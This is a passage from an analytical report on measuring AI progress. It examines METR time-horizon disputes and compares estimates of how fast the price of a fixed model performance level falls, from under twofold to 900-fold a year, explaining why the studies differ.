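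Naam argues that time horizons are far shorter on real work, even within AI research. By extending METR's results with ECI scores, he estimated a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

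METR's original study also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in its later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. METR and Naam therefore agree that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. But Naam takes the internal data as proof that the charts are wrong, whereas METR presents its horizon as a measurement of a particular set of tasks and has started to test messier ones separately.

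Part of Naam's gap may come from applying an 80% success threshold to unscreened work. METR removes broken or unclear tasks, but an employee's request may be impossible or need a file that the model cannot open. If more than a fifth of requests failed for such reasons regardless of length, even a perfect model would have an 80% horizon of zero. Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument, could explain a low internal horizon, but they would not by themselves explain its slow growth unless they were also becoming more common.

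Another common complaint is that nobody would hire a worker who fails half the time. METR publishes the 80% horizon partly for this reason, and its trend is very similar to that of the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty checks could ruin the result. If 1% of the checks wrongly failed a correct answer, a model that never made a mistake would score only 99%. Since METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend, it considers the 50% horizon good enough for tracking the pace of progress. For a company deciding whether to let a model work unchecked, the horizons at higher success rates matter more. In the worked example above, the model's 50% horizon is 103 minutes, but the same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about two minutes.

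## Measuring progress by the price of a fixed level of performance

Votes, index points and time horizons leave out what a model costs to run. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mostly because researchers priced different things and compared different models.

### The price-performance frontier

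Plotting each model's score against its cost lets readers compare models on both. The models that no other model beats on both score and cost form the price-performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. A buyer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a model outside it.

The table below does this for seven models tested on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the costs of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the costs of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put the cost of Claude Opus 5 at 26% below Fable 5's.

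| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | about $2.04 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | No, Opus 5 beats it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 | No, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 beat it |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | No, Kimi K3 beats it |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 | Yes |

Extra points cost more near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol scores two points higher than Kimi K3 for 10 cents more per task, while Opus 5 scores two points higher than Sol for another dollar. Adding more models or effort settings to the table might eliminate some of the four remaining entries too.

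The frontier also changes quickly. Opus 4.8 was the highest-scoring available model in mid-June, but by mid-July two rivals scored higher at a lower price. Within eight days in July, three new models appeared at or below $0.32 per task, the price GLM-5.2 had set a week earlier.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compare models on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. In November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle parts of the frontier, and closed models mostly held the top end.

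### What Artificial Analysis counts as cost

As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* plots version 5.0.2 of its index against cost per task. It draws a "Pareto line" through the frontier and labels the high-score, low-cost corner the "most attractive quadrant".

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost in three steps. It adds up the bill for each benchmark, divides by the number of tasks, and weights the result by the benchmark's share of the index:

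cost per task = Σ (weight of benchmark × bill for benchmark / number of tasks).

If a benchmark with 100 tasks costs $50 to run, or 50 cents per task, and has a weight of 15%, it adds 7.5 cents to the weighted cost per task. This cost covers the tokens in the model's input, reasoning and answer. It also covers caching, in which a provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when that text appears again. Artificial Analysis bases the cached share on live measurements of how often the model typically benefits from caching, because the rate on the day of the test may be unusual.

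Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the model used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. Without promotional pricing, it would cost more per task than Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's more expensive line.

Costs from different dates, like scores, are hard to compare because the methods and tasks change. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5's cost at $3.25 per task in June and $2.75 in July. On 30 July it changed its method, which raised all costs slightly. Version 5 of the index then used different tasks.

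### Fitting a rate to the cheapest models

The frontier describes prices at a single date. To get a rate of decline, the simplest approach is to fix a score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Suppose the threshold is 60% and three invented models each set a new low price:

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Natural log of price | Price on fitted line |
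|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 60% | $16 | 2.77 | $12.70 |
| B | January 2025 | 64% | $2 | 0.69 | $3.17 |
| C | January 2026 | 61% | $1 | 0 | $0.79 |

The line falls by 1.386 a year. Since e^1.386 is about 4, the line implies that the price of reaching 60% falls fourfold a year, halving every six months. This single rate doesn't show that the actual price fell eightfold in the first year and only twofold in the second.

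This threshold method is very sensitive to small differences in score. If C had scored 59%, it would not count, and the estimate from A and B alone would be an eightfold price decline a year. The method can also overstate how fast the price falls, because it uses only the dates on which a new low price appeared. If no cheaper model came out before January 2028, the fitted rate would still be fourfold a year, although the price would have fallen only 16-fold in four years, or twofold a year.

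An early and widely quoted estimate comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a blog post for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It estimated how fast the price of the cheapest model scoring at least 42 on MMLU had fallen, using little more than the first and last prices. In November 2021 the cheapest such model was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, or tenfold a year. Appenzeller found a similar rate for a score of 83, based on less data.

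The estimated rate depends heavily on the starting date. GPT-3 opened to the public in November 2021, the starting date used here, but OpenAI had launched it at the same price in June 2020. Counting from the launch, the same total fall in price works out to about fivefold a year.

### Epoch's price study

In March 2025 Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and Arena's ratings. It set a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier models, and required at least four record-low prices for each trend. The price was a weighted average that counted input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the trend, with a median of 50-fold.

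The best-known result is for GPT-4's level on GPQA-Diamond, a score of 33%:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
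| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but almost the whole drop took place in the first 14 months, and the price then hardly moved. The average decline is 27-fold a year from the first price to the last, and 18-fold a year over the full two years to Epoch's publication. The threshold is also low, since guessing on GPQA's four-option questions scores 25%. Epoch had no GPQA score for this first version of GPT-4, so it assumed that this version had done as well as a slightly later one.

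The evidence for the 900-fold figure is much weaker. The figure matches the price trend for GPT-4o's level on GPQA-Diamond, a score of 53%, but that trend is based on only four models released within seven months. Across the first three, the price fell from $7.50 to $2.19. The fourth, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model, scored exactly 53% and lowered the price to $0.12. Epoch's GPQA scores have a standard error of about 3 points, so Phi 4 could easily have scored below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would then have set the next record lows, and the same method would have given a decline of about 150-fold a year.

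At the other end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months, or about 9-fold per year.

Epoch's price list covers 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold but contains only 36 different price observations, so many of the trends depend on the same few cheap models. The median is therefore a better summary than the extremes. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

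### One equation for models at every score

Gundlach and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using models with different scores in one regression:

ln(benchmark cost) = β0 + β1 × ln(s/(1 - s)) + β2 × t + error.

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, and t is time in years. The score enters as s/(1 - s), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because scores flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%. The coefficient β1 measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date. Progress is measured by β2, the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. For example, a β2 of -1.67 means cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

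The cost of running a benchmark was calculated by multiplying the number of tokens each model used in Epoch's tests by the lowest token prices on Artificial Analysis' website. Old prices came from Internet Archive copies of the site, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Each price change added a data point, giving 138 points from 93 models on GPQA-Diamond but only 21 from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

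The main results use only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. The figures are yearly declines, with 90% intervals in brackets. AIME refers to the mock version of the mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | Open-weight frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
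| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Too little data | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

The paper's headline figure is that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A factor of 1 would mean no change, and a factor below 1 would mean a rise. The figure has good support for science questions and competition mathematics. For frontier models, the cost of a given score halved about every 5.0 months on GPQA-Diamond and every 3.4 months on AIME. The figure has very little support for programming, because the central estimate on SWE-bench Verified is similar but rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no decline.

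Gundlach and colleagues made several choices that affect these estimates. They dropped models with a price of zero, which they consider promotional offers and which have no logarithm. The two cheapest models in Artificial Analysis' December comparison also cost $0.00. They left out price rises too, because these usually happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. That makes sense for a study of efficiency, but customers who depend on the old model pay more, and omitting rises tends to steepen the estimated decline. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats several prices of one model as independent observations.

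The largest problem is that the equation assumes the cost declines at the same rate at every score. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA-Diamond results into bands by score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band (halving every 2.4 months) and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest (halving every 16 months, almost). In the band from 40% to 60%, the cost dropped too abruptly for a straight line to fit well. The 5.3-fold figure averages over these rates, so a buyer with a particular task could see costs fall much faster or much more slowly.

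### The cost of a solved problem

A model that is cheap per attempt may be expensive per correct answer if it often fails. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability of success accounts for this, and Erol and colleagues call the result the cost-of-pass. For example, if an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds 40% of the time, a solved problem costs 5 cents on average. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol's team found the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024. These rates differ almost eightfold, even though both benchmarks test mathematics.

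PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) applies the same formula in advice to businesses, arguing that a model at a quarter of the price is not cheaper if it needs three tries. By the formula, however, three tries come to 75% of the price of one attempt with the expensive model. The cheaper model costs more only if it needs more than four tries, or if checking and repeating the work adds enough expense.

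PitchBook's other point, that the formula treats attempts as independent, is sounder. A model that misreads a task will probably misread it again. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the other half. The formula predicts two attempts per solved problem, but the first attempt solves half the tasks and further attempts never solve the rest. Models seem to behave much like this in METR's data, where Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task usually had the same outcome. Cost per solved problem therefore makes weak, cheap models look better than they are.

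### WeirdML and Aider Polyglot

On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. By summer 2025, Llama 3.3 70B could match its performance for $0.0014 per task, about 430 times less. That is a 16-fold decline per year over the 26 months to August 2025, or about 60-fold per year if the period ends with Llama 3.3's release in December 2024.

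A fuller estimate uses the price of the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps. It includes prices for every month, even those without a new low, which avoids one of the threshold method's biases. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, allows the same analysis over about one year.

The usual headline for both is that costs halve every two months or so. That depends on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression minimises the errors in cost, while other versions minimise the errors in time, or both together:

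| Errors minimised | Halving time, WeirdML | Decline per year | Halving time, Aider Polyglot | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cost | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| In both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| In time | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

A difference of weeks in the halving time becomes a hundredfold difference in the yearly rate. The first row is the most appropriate, because the dates are exact and the question is what a given score costs at a given date. It is also the closest to the regressions by Epoch and by Gundlach and colleagues. By that estimate, the price fell roughly 30-fold a year on both benchmarks.

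Even this estimate may be slightly too fast. The WeirdML costs come from runs in 2025 but are assigned to each model's release date. Closed models rarely change price after release, but some open-weight models were probably more expensive when they came out. The Aider Polyglot data also lack many small, cheap models.

### Token prices with no adjustment for quality

Estimates based only on token prices show the slowest declines. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted exponential curves to 62 input prices from 2020 to 2026, divided into three tiers.

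| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Halving time | Decline per year | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 3% |

None of the curves fits well, and for flagship models time explains almost none of the variation in price. The rates also aren't adjusted for quality. A flagship model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, so value can improve greatly even when the price stays the same.

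Defining the tiers by price also hides some price declines. A middle-tier model whose price drops below $0.50 moves to the economy tier, so its low price never appears in the middle tier's trend. In any tier with a lower limit, prices can fall only to that limit. Du also applies the limits inconsistently, since the paper's example of a middle-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, well inside the flagship range. Across all tiers, the median price fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, about fourfold a year and faster than the trend in any single tier. Part of that decline comes from the arrival of many small models.

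### The newest figures

The newest fitted rates on named benchmarks come from Gundlach and colleagues, published in March 2026 with prices up to November 2025. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argued that the cost of a given capability level falls fast. A summary of that newsletter, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), gives the rate as 5 to 10 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same range, but they used Epoch's benchmark data, so the two estimates may not be independent. Zhu's main estimate for quality-adjusted prices, also from 2026, is lower, at about twofold a year.

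Artificial Analysis now charts the cost per task and the output price of the cheapest models over time, using thresholds on its Progress Index.

The lowest price for a score of about 60 on the Intelligence Index fell almost sixfold in 11 weeks in 2026. In June, the only model scoring 60 was Claude Fable 5, at $3.25 per task. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 for $0.55 per task, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 for $0.58, and GLM-5.3 scored 60 for $0.68.

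At that pace, the price would fall 4,000-fold in a year. Starting from Fable 5's July cost of $2.75 instead of $3.25 would lower the figure to about 1,900-fold, so the extrapolation is worthless as a forecast. Small changes to the index and the cost method over the summer add to the uncertainty. The sixfold drop is still informative. The first model to reach a new level often costs far more than it needs to, because its maker was aiming for the highest score, and competitors can soon match it for much less. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that a model costing $0.10 could match AIME performance that had cost $1.00 three months earlier, although their fitted decline over a year is only 11.7-fold.

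Later launches brought smaller gains. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. It also reported that, at a much lower level of performance, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 at a third of the cost.

### Why the estimates range from under 2 to 900

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Decline per year |
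|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Tokens within a price tier, at any quality | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, score held fixed | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Appenzeller | Tokens, at a fixed MMLU score | 2021 to 2024 | 10-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A solved mathematics problem | Up to 2025 | 3.2- to 24.5-fold |
| WeirdML and Aider Polyglot | Whole task, at a fixed score | 2023 to 2025 | About 30-fold |
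| Epoch AI | Tokens, at a fixed score | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower results partly to pricing the whole benchmark, since newer models use more tokens. This explains less of the gap with Epoch's results than one might expect, because Epoch excluded reasoning models, whose token prices it considered misleading, and checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test. In the check with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the full cost fell 200-fold. The choice between the two measures matters more for data from 2025 onwards, when reasoning models were among the cheapest ways to reach a high score.

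Their second explanation is that Epoch's data include the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But when Epoch removed all data from before January 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold a year to 200-fold. Both studies can be right if the decline slowed sharply in 2025, and Du's data offer some support for this. By Du's measure, the quality available for a given price rose about fourfold between early and late 2024, but only 4% over the following year. That measure relies on rough quality scores, though, and the WeirdML trend continued into summer 2025 without an obvious break.

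The choice of models has a clearer effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, including models off the frontier lowers the estimated price decline by a third to two-thirds. Epoch's method, the most selective, keeps only record-low prices, often just four or five, so one unusually cheap model can multiply the estimated decline.

The level of performance probably affects the measured rate of price decline most, since the rate varies almost 20-fold between levels within a single study. Prices at low levels have little room left to fall. By October 2024, a model could match GPT-3's MMLU score for $0.07 per million tokens, and few customers would notice if that price halved again. Prices at new levels start high and attract the most competition. They can fall quickly even while the best available model becomes more expensive, because each new leader sets a new level at a new price.

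## What price data cannot show about progress

A model's list price consists of the provider's computing cost plus a margin, so it can fall even if no model becomes more efficient. The relationship can also be written as a product:

price per token = computing per token × cost per unit of computing × markup,

where the markup is the price divided by the cost. Suppose a provider spends $2 to serve a million tokens and charges $10, a markup of 5. Better software then halves the computing each token needs, new chips make computing 1.5 times cheaper, and a rival forces the markup down to 2.5. The cost falls to 67 cents and the price to $1.67, a sixth of what it was. Customers see only the sixfold drop. If nothing had improved, the provider could have offered the same price by selling slightly below cost.

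The cause of falling prices matters when extrapolating the trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* that price cuts caused by competition end once prices reach the competitive level, whereas technical improvement could continue for longer.

### Separating algorithms, chips and margins

AI companies rarely publish what it costs to run their models, so in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models instead. Anyone with enough chips can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the price decline among open-weight models on the price-performance frontier by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms. "Algorithms" here covers everything that saves computing, including smaller models that match the scores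 of larger ones and designs that use only part of the network for each token. Du's example is DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and so needs about 18 times less computing than if it used them all.

| Yearly decline in the cost of a given score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
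| Part due to hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Part left for algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Extra decline when closed models are included | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three. The last row is the method's closest measure of shrinking margins, but it is weak evidence. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for all frontier models and for open-weight ones overlap almost completely, so the two rates could easily be the same. On AIME, the faster decline could come from competition or from techniques that closed companies keep to themselves.

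The hardware step appears to contain a slip. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. They cite Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. A 30% gain in performance per dollar lowers the cost of fixed performance by only 23%, and the right divisor would be 1.3. Newer hardware estimates give other results again:

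| Hardware improvement per year | Basis | Left for algorithms, GPQA-Diamond | Left for algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30-fold | 30% more performance per dollar | 3.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.43-fold | 30% lower cost, as in the paper | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.49-fold | Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025 | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 2-fold | Epoch's approximate rate since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |

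The last two rows use a later study by Epoch AI, which divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. Most of the price data in *The Price of Progress* come from that later period. But providers were still running older chips, so their costs probably fell more slowly than they would have on the newest hardware alone. Costs also differ between providers. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch priced it at what Google paid its manufacturing partners.

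Correcting the slip raises the estimate by only 10%, which is small compared with its interval of 1.5 to 6.8. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the uncorrected figure of 3.2 half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress, while describing the hardware part as 1.3-fold. These two numbers are inconsistent, because the 3.2 comes from dividing by 1.43.

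### How much depends on the choice of models

Restricting the sample to the price-performance frontier matters far more than the hardware figure. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4 that includes no decline. The paper's hardware adjustment lowers the factor to 0.85, which would mean models needed about 18% more computing each year for the same score. On AIME, the same calculation gives a 1.9-fold yearly improvement.

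Algorithms almost certainly did not get worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of models off the frontier were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the benchmark does not test. That is plausible, but the paper's method of selecting frontier models also steepens the decline. The earliest models have few predecessors that could beat them on both score and cost, so most stay in the sample even if they are ordinary. A later model stays only if it is unusually good or cheap.

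Such a rule can produce a falling price without any progress. If 50 equally good models came out one after another, with prices that varied randomly by a typical factor of two, the cheapest would usually cost about a fifth as much as the first. The effect is smaller, but in the same direction, in a regression that uses many scores and all the surviving models. The threefold figure is therefore better read as the improvement in the best available offers than as the progress of open-weight models in general.

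In their earlier post, the researchers avoided the hardware adjustment by comparing old and new models at prices from a single period, mid-2025, when all providers could use current chips. Regressions on open-weight models gave a decline of 3- to 4-fold a year. Selecting only the record-low prices within bands of similar scores again gave a much faster estimate, 7- to 28-fold a year with an average of about 12. A 3-fold annual decline is at the low end of the team's range.

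The other assumption, that open-weight prices are close to cost, is reasonable but hard to check. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that companies often charge much more to run their own open-weight models than outside providers do, so they used the lowest price. Even that price can include a profit margin, or be below cost because the provider wants to win customers.

Closed models have more room for price cuts than open ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence. If both kinds cost the same to run, the markup on closed models would be ten times as high, and competition alone could eventually lower their prices tenfold. Closed models may also be larger, faster or better in ways the scores don't measure, so the real difference in markup is probably smaller.

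Du divides the decline differently, attributing -0.9% of it to graphics chips and 103.7% to a residual. Du reads the residual as innovation in software and model design, but it also includes everything else the other terms leave out, such as shrinking margins. The rest of Du's paper suggests that margins did shrink. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes that price gap as proof of market power, but it could also mean that R1 was cheaper to run or that DeepSeek priced it below cost.

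### Why the best model costs more to run

While the price of a fixed score was falling, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The exact rates are uncertain because each of the three benchmarks had only five to seven record-setting models. Both trends can occur together, as in this invented case of a benchmark with 200 questions:

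| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | 50% | $10 | 1,000 | $2.00 |
| Best model, second year | 75% | $5 | 10,000 | $10.00 |
| Small model, second year | 50% | $1 | 1,000 | $0.20 |

In one year, the best model's token price halved, but the cost of running it rose fivefold because it used ten times as many tokens. The cost of a 50% score fell tenfold over the same period. A chart of any one of these three numbers would mislead readers about the other two.

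Real models show similar differences in token use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same AIME probability problem, and both solved it. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash was priced at only $3 per million but used 12,335 tokens, which cost 3.7 cents. Across eight models and nine benchmarks, the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost in 55 of 252 comparisons. Excluding reasoning tokens removed 70% of these reversals. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons.

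Even one model's running cost can be hard to measure. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens could vary up to 9.7-fold between runs of the same question. When Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on 30 AIME problems, the median cost per problem was 10 cents, but one problem cost $1.99, 31% of the total. Costs based on a single run of a small benchmark therefore need margins of error, just as scores do.

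More recent data also show that new top scores cost much more than scores reached earlier. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models three times each on 50 questions about analog circuits. In November 2026, a score of about 88% cost under $3 for all 150 answers, and a score of about 95% cost $8. The top score, 98%, was 3.5 points higher and cost $20 more. Gemini 4 Carbon, which set that score, costs the same per token as Gemini 4 Argon but wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer.

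Reaching a given score on Razavi-Bench became much cheaper, but correct answers did not. The median fully correct answer cost 5.2 cents with models released before 2026 and 3.9 cents with those released since July 2026. Zhang and colleagues compared costs within each question and found that the cost of a correct answer had risen, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

### Progress at constant cost

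If the best models cost more each year, some of their improvement may come from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reversing their price regression, so that it predicted the score from time and cost:

ln(s/(1 - s)) = γ0 + γ1 × t + γ2 × log(cost).

As before, s is the score as a fraction, and t is time in years. The coefficient γ1 is the yearly improvement at constant cost. Fitting the equation without the cost term gives the ordinary trend. The results for GPQA-Diamond depend on which models are in the sample:

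| Sample | Data points | Ordinary yearly trend | Yearly trend at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Record-setting models | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A trend of 1.30 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1.30, or 3.7, each year, while 0.68 multiplies them by 2.0. Starting from a score of 50%, a model would reach 79% after a year at the ordinary rate and 66% at constant cost. The doubling time of the odds goes from 6.4 months to 12.2. In this sample, a tenfold increase in cost improved the score about as much as ten months of progress. (The paper does not state the base of its logarithm, but only base 10 reproduces its 5.3-fold price decline.)

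The 53 data points on the price-performance frontier include cheap and expensive models from similar dates, which makes it possible to separate the effects of time and cost. They show how much efficient models improved for someone with a fixed budget. The selection rule exaggerates the link between cost and score because it removes many expensive models that scored poorly. The full sample of models avoids this problem, and its trend still falls by 39% when cost is held constant, so the effect of cost on the trend is probably real.

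The seven record-setters show how fast the top score rose regardless of cost. Their scores rose almost linearly, and time alone explains 97% of the variation, leaving almost nothing for cost to explain. These models provide no evidence that higher spending drove the records, but they don't prove that spending was unimportant either, since there are only seven of them and no cheap models for comparison.

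Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the frontier on GPQA-Diamond advanced 48% faster than it would have at constant cost. This figure compares the unadjusted trend among record-setting models (1.00) with the cost-adjusted trend in the larger sample (0.68), so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. Adjusting for cost within the record-setting sample did not change the trend.

Holding cost constant has a smaller effect on other benchmarks. On the price-performance frontier, it lowers the yearly trend from 2.60 to 2.20 on AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Models under tight budgets improved almost as fast as the rest on both tests, but their progress levelled off on GPQA-Diamond. AI's progress therefore depends more on higher spending for some tasks than for others.

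### What the price lists leave out

A price series can begin only when someone sells a model with the required ability. No model on sale could score 90% on Razavi-Bench until Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Going from impossible to expensive was arguably the largest improvement for users, but rates of price decline don't capture it. Models that companies use internally also have no public price, so a company could become much more efficient long before customers see the gains.

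Companies also seldom change the price of an old model. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI still listed o1 at $60 per million output tokens in September 2026, although its newer o3 cost $8. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a closed model in their dataset. If computing gets cheaper while a model's price stays the same, the provider's margin grows and the price list does not reflect the improvement.

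The listed price is often not what customers pay. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) collected 14 list prices in August 2026 and found that eight had special conditions, including temporary launch discounts and surcharges for very long inputs. Large customers negotiate discounts that are rarely public, and providers charge less for work that can wait. In comparisons that use the cheapest provider, part of a fall in price may reflect slower service. Subscriptions are even harder to include in these comparisons because a flat monthly fee has no fixed price per token.

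Caching discounts affect long tasks most, because the model rereads much of the same text at each step. Cached tokens make up much of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them and used current prices throughout. Their programming estimate therefore does not reflect any past change in the price of cached tokens.

The amount of text in a token varies between models. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model splits the same text into twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models do. The Qwen model had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per request.

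Most historical prices survive only in archived web pages, and many of these are missing. If a price falls in January and the next saved page is from July, the decline appears six months late. Gundlach and colleagues warn that gaps of this length could distort their estimates.

Changing data sources can distort estimates even more. Zhu first used archived pages up to July 2026 and live pages for August, and estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, the roughly twofold rate given in the previous section. But the apparent fall in August came from the live pages, which covered different models. Among the 203 models listed in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu's revised estimate, from November 2026, uses data only up to July and gives a decline of 0.51 log points a year, or 1.7-fold.

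Small models may also look better on old benchmarks than in ordinary use, because of the tuning and leaked questions described earlier. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gave both as reasons why estimates probably overstate how cheaply later models match earlier ones. If so, the cost of a given test score would fall faster than the cost of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

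Shortages have the opposite effect. In 2026, demand for AI exceeded the supply of memory and advanced chips, which can raise the cost of computing even while models become more efficient. Suppose models need half as much computing as a year earlier, but computing costs 20% more. If the markup stays the same, the price falls only 1.7-fold. Dividing that by the usual 1.3-fold hardware improvement would give an algorithmic gain of 1.3-fold, when the true gain was twofold. Epoch's chip price series ends in 2025, so it cannot be used to correct for this. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which is consistent with a shortage but also with a lull in releases of cheap models.

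### How statisticians adjust for quality

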